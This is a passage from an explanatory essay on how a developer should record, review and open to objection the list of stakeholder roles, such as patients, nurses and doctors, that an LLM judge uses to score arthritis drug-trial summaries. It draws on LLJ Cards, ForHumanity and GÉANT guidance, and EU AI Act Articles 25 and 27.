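| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Patient whose doctor reads the summary for her |
| Ground for including it | The summaries affect her treatment, although she never sees them |
| What it judges | Whether the doctor would learn about fatigue, side effects and effects on daily life |
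| Filled by | Newly diagnosed patients: a persona, with the exact model version and prompt. Long-term patients: ratings from 20 patients, with recruitment continuing |
| Weight | 0.15 |
| Influence at the last audit | Removing it changed 22 of 500 pairs, and a plain rerun changed 15. Removing both patient roles changed 95 |
| Known gaps | Too few long-term patients, and none who need an interpreter (a separate role, still empty) |
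| Person responsible | Helen Marsh, evaluation lead |
| Version and date | Version 3, 1 December 2026. Next review by 1 June 2027 |

The reason for including a role also determines when the developer may remove it. A statistician is on the list for what she knows, so her role could end once a reliable automatic check does the same job. The patient is on the list because the summaries affect her, so her role should last as long as doctors use the summaries to prescribe, even if a nurse could supply everything she knows.

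The entry has to name the exact model behind a persona because companies may update or withdraw their models without notice, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. The persona could then start judging differently even though nobody had edited the entry, and the audit results would describe a model no longer in use.

Much of the record can be public, but it shouldn't identify individual patients. Twenty long-term patients from one clinic might be easy to recognise if the record broke them down by age and ethnicity. European law also limits what a developer may keep. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (text on EUR-Lex), lets developers process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The record can keep the audit's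 totals after the raw data is deleted.

### Exclusions and empty roles

The record should keep the roles that the developer rejected apart from those it accepted but couldn't fill.

| Role | Status | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with arthritis | Excluded | The hospital uses the summaries only for adults | Reopen if a paediatric ward starts using them |
| Drug maker | Excluded from scoring, but may report errors | It gains from flattering summaries | Reconsider at the yearly review |
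| Patient who needs an interpreter | Accepted, empty | The developer has recruited nobody | Keep recruiting through clinics |
| Patient planning a pregnancy | Proposed | A patient organisation named her during the audit | Decide by 1 March 2027 |

Without the last column, an exclusion can easily become permanent. An engineer who joins two years later will see that the list has no role for children and may assume that someone decided to exclude them for every use of the summaries.

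### What LLJ Cards ask about affected people

*LLJ Cards* is probably the closest thing to a standard form for such a record. Chehbouni and colleagues divide its 45 questions among five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the prototype, the final pipeline and the evaluation of the judge. Two of the questions are directly about perspective, namely what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. Before the developer added patients, the honest answers might have been that the criteria missed fatigue and embedded rheumatologists' values.

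The form is weaker on the people the scores affect. The questions under "Stakeholders" cover the context of use, the evaluation's intended audience, and the background of the people who use the judge. The arthritis developer could answer all three fully without mentioning patients, by writing that it is building a commercial product, that the product team will read the scores, and that the team consists of engineers and two clinicians.

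Affected people come up elsewhere on the cards. One question is about how the task affects different populations, which Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate with content moderation tools that are biased against Black and queer communities online. Others are about what harm could follow from incorrect results or from using the results to make decisions. A careful developer would mention patients here, but as people whom a mistake might hurt. The form has no question about whether they have any part in deciding what counts as a mistake.

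Chehbouni and colleagues suggest consulting the intended audience while the judge is a prototype, because a small trial can include more perspectives. But the arthritis evaluator's intended audience is the product team.

None of the 45 questions covers which roles the developer considered and rejected, or how somebody outside the project could object. A developer could fix this by adding two questions, one about who bears the consequences of the scores without using the system and one about how those people can challenge the list. The cards are new, and Chehbouni and colleagues, who drew them from published research, report no trial of whether filling them in leads to better evaluators.

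### Fixing the list before seeing the results

Suppose the developer compares a new version of its summariser with the old one. The new version scores 0.4 points higher with doctors and 0.3 higher with researchers, but 0.1 lower with nurses, 0.2 lower with patients who read the summaries, and 0.6 lower with patients whose doctors read them. With equal weights, the new version scores 0.04 points lower on average. If the developer drops the last role, it scores 0.10 higher.

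A developer who has seen these figures can always find a reason to drop that role. For example, the developer could correctly say that its persona is unreliable for long-term patients. But this was also true before the comparison, when the developer was content to use the role.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and each of five roles has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. If the roles' results are independent, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A developer who decides afterwards which role matters most will therefore often find an improvement that is only luck. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcomes in advance for much the same reason.

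But a developer also learns from early results. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a pilot phase, in which the developer may revise the criteria or even the definition of what it is measuring, as long as it documents the changes. This is compatible with finalizing the list before scoring if the pilot uses different summaries from the real comparison. The developer can change the list freely during the pilot, then finalize it, send a dated copy to the auditor, and only then score the summaries in the real comparison.

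Sometimes the final results will show that the list really is missing a role. The developer should then report the results under the list it had already set, add the role to the next version, and publish the new scores next to the old ones.

### When to review the list

Each version of the list is fixed, but anyone can propose a role at any time, and the developer decides on proposals between versions. This reconciles a fixed list with the advice in *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, a draft guide from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems. The guide recommends treating any list that an organisation draws up internally as incomplete, or "always open".

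Some events should trigger a review at once: use of the summaries on another hospital ward, entry into a new country, an incident, a complaint, or a change to the judge's underlying model. Another ward means new patients to consider. A new country may bring new roles even if the product stays the same, because nurses may prescribe there, or insurers may decide which drugs patients can have. If a patient falls ill after her doctor relied on a summary that left out the trial's age limit, the developer should correct the summary and ask whether any role would have noticed the omission.

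Slow changes won't set off any of these triggers, so the developer also needs to review the list at regular intervals. GÉANT, which runs a network connecting research and education institutions across Europe, recommends a similar practice to its software teams. *Best practices for software maturity improvement* (Walter, Marovic and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 recommended practices for these teams. One is to publish the list of stakeholders and their representatives, "involve and retire" stakeholders periodically, and keep asking the people on the list whom else to include.

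Walter and colleagues warn that an outdated list may no longer reflect the balance of interests. If the list omits relevant people, the project may drift, or people with no official role may influence its decisions. Their advice is based on a survey of GÉANT's teams and the observations of its software managers, so it shows what experienced people recommend, but not how much following it helps.

GÉANT's stakeholders include national research networks, which have staff to answer a letter, but a patient representative may step down because she is too ill. The developer should then keep her role on the list and mark it vacant until someone else takes over.

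Anyone should be able to propose a role, including a nurse at the hospital or an engineer who notices something odd in the scores. Whoever has authority over that part of the list decides on the proposal. For effects on daily life, that could be the patient organisation. The person responsible for the entry makes sure that they decide, and records the decision.

### Comparing scores from different versions

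Changing the list changes the scores even if the summaries stay the same. For example, adding the patient to the clinician and the researcher lowered summary A from 8.50 to 6.33 and raised summary B from 7.00 to 7.33. If the developer requires a score of at least 7.2, summary A passes under the first list and fails under the second, while summary B does the opposite. The developer should therefore review any pass mark after each change to the list.

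The effect is harder to see when the summariser changes at the same time. Suppose the developer scores the same 500 trials with both summarisers and both lists. (The averages are invented.)

| | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Old summariser | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| New summariser | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The new summariser scores 0.6 points higher than the old one under the new list and 0.1 points lower under the old list, so whether it has improved depends on which list is right. The developer can see this only by filling in all four cells. If it looked only at the current score each time, it would see a fall from 8.0 to 7.4 and might conclude that the new summariser was worse, although the change of list alone lowered the score by 1.2 points.

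To compare a revised list with the old one on new summaries, a developer has to keep the old version working, including its prompts, weights and ratings. If a company withdraws the model behind a persona, the developer can no longer run the old version. It can still compare the two lists on summaries that the old version has already scored, if it saved each role's scores separately.

Averages can also hide changes in ranking, so the developer should count the pairs that change order between versions, as in the audit, and read a sample of them. If the new role was supposed to reward summaries that mention fatigue but most of the changed pairs differ only in length, the role isn't working as intended.

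### How an affected person could object

People can use an objection procedure only if they know the list exists, and a patient whose doctor reads the summary for her is unlikely to see a form on the developer's website. The hospital could mention the summariser in the leaflet that comes with a new prescription, and patient organisations could tell their members about the list.

The first step should require little from her. ForHumanity notes that people can identify their own stake in a system, so she could just describe on the form how the summaries affect her and what the current roles miss. She can't see the scores, so it would be unreasonable to expect her to prove that the evaluator ignores her, but the developer can test for that.

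Suppose a patient with poor eyesight complains that the summaries in a public app put side effects in tables, which his screen reader turns into a string of numbers. The developer writes 50 pairs of summaries, each pair giving the same facts once in a table and once in sentences, and finds that the evaluator rates the table version higher in 45 of them. The patient's complaint is correct, and the existing role for patients who read the summaries didn't cover him.

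He may not need a separate role, though. The developer could add a criterion on tables to the existing role and ask some screen-reader users to check the result. If they disagree with other patients about many things besides tables, a new role would be more appropriate.

The developer should run a test after a single complaint, because if it waited for a hundred, complaints from people with rare conditions would never lead to one. It should also set a deadline for deciding, perhaps 60 days, and the person who decides shouldn't be the person who drew up the list. If the developer rejects the complaint, it should publish the reason with the other exclusions, and the patient can ask an outside reviewer to look again. Until the complaint is settled, the record should show it as a possible gap so that hospitals reading the record know about it.

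### How an open list can go wrong

A procedure that is open to everyone is easiest for organised groups to use. Suppose a patient group funded by a drug maker gets 400 members to send the same letter, asking for a role for "patients who want hopeful summaries". A developer that counted letters would rank this request above the complaint about screen readers. The developer should treat identical letters as one argument, ask the group who funds it, and ask some patients outside the group about the request.

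Organised groups can also gain influence by having their role split. With nine equally weighted roles, each has 11% of the weight. If a group persuades the developer to split its role into three, the group holds three of 11 roles, or 27% of the weight. The developer can prevent this by dividing the old role's weight among the new ones. Anyone who thinks the group deserves more weight would then have to argue for that separately.

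Keeping organised groups out altogether would be a mistake, because people who are ill and isolated may have nobody else to speak for them. The record should name the organisation behind each proposal, so that others can judge the organisation's motives.

If the list only grows, each role has less influence on the result, even when every addition is well-founded. In a list of nine equally weighted roles, a patient who prefers summary B by six points moves the average difference by about 0.67. In a list of 30, she moves it by 0.2. Narrow concerns, such as a warning for people planning a pregnancy, may be better handled as requirements that every summary on a relevant drug has to meet.

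A developer may mistakenly retire a role that still affects what the model writes. After a year of training, for example, every summary may report the results on fatigue. Removing the patient role would then change hardly any rankings, and the developer might decide that the role no longer has any effect. But the summariser may be mentioning fatigue because the role rewards it. Without the role, the summariser could learn in later rounds of training to drop fatigue again to save space. Before retiring a role, the developer should repeat the audit's test of influence with some summaries worse than any the model now writes.

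A developer may also keep a role for show. The patient role looks good in a sales presentation even if its weight is too small to change anything, or if no patient has rated a summary for three years. One remedy is to make entries expire, so that a role is marked "empty" when no member of the group has given a rating in the past 12 months, and stays that way until somebody does. This costs money every year, but it keeps the record from showing support that the developer no longer has.

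### What the law requires

A patient who gets nowhere with the developer might turn to a regulator. Article 27 of the AI Act does require some organisations to identify the people an AI system is likely to affect. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system covered by the article. The assessment has to cover:

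- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what happens if the risks materialise, including arrangements for complaints

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights and identify the groups likely to be affected. They must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment if they consider any part of it out of date. This resembles a list of roles with a procedure for updating it, but Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult the people they identify.

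Under the July 2026 amendments, the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027, and organisations may reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. In November 2026 the Commission released a draft questionnaire that organisations will have to use once it is final. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027, so a patient organisation could still suggest adding a question about how an organisation found the groups it lists. Organisations that want to do more can already get advice. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases. Mantelero's (2026) note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, has a section on participation but isn't official guidance.

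Article 27 probably wouldn't cover the arthritis summariser. It applies to a list of sensitive uses, such as triage in emergency care, and summarising drug trials for doctors isn't one of them. The summariser might count as high-risk if it qualified as a medical device, but Article 27 doesn't apply to that separate category.

The article applies even less directly to the evaluator, because it concerns the system that an organisation uses on or for people, while the evaluator is used earlier, during training and testing. This changes if the evaluator itself judges people. A public university that used an LLM judge to mark exams would be using a high-risk system, and would have to list the students and others the system affects.

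Article 25 may come closer to covering evaluators in general. It requires a company that supplies tools, services or components "used or integrated in" a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. A company that sold an evaluator to the maker of a medical device might fall under this rule, but it is unclear whether a tool used only in training is used "in" the finished system. The rule also exempts tools under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Even where the rule applies, it gives patients no say over the evaluator.

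The amendments also let the EU's AI Office act on complaints about the systems it supervises, most of which are built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider. But a complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and leaving patients out of an evaluator does not in itself breach Article 27 or Article 25.

Other frameworks for assessing AI risks and impacts are voluntary, including the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA. They bind a developer only if a law or contract requires their use. For the arthritis evaluator, a contract is the most realistic route. The hospital group could refuse to buy the summariser unless the developer publishes its role list, answers objections by a deadline and tells the group whenever the list changes.
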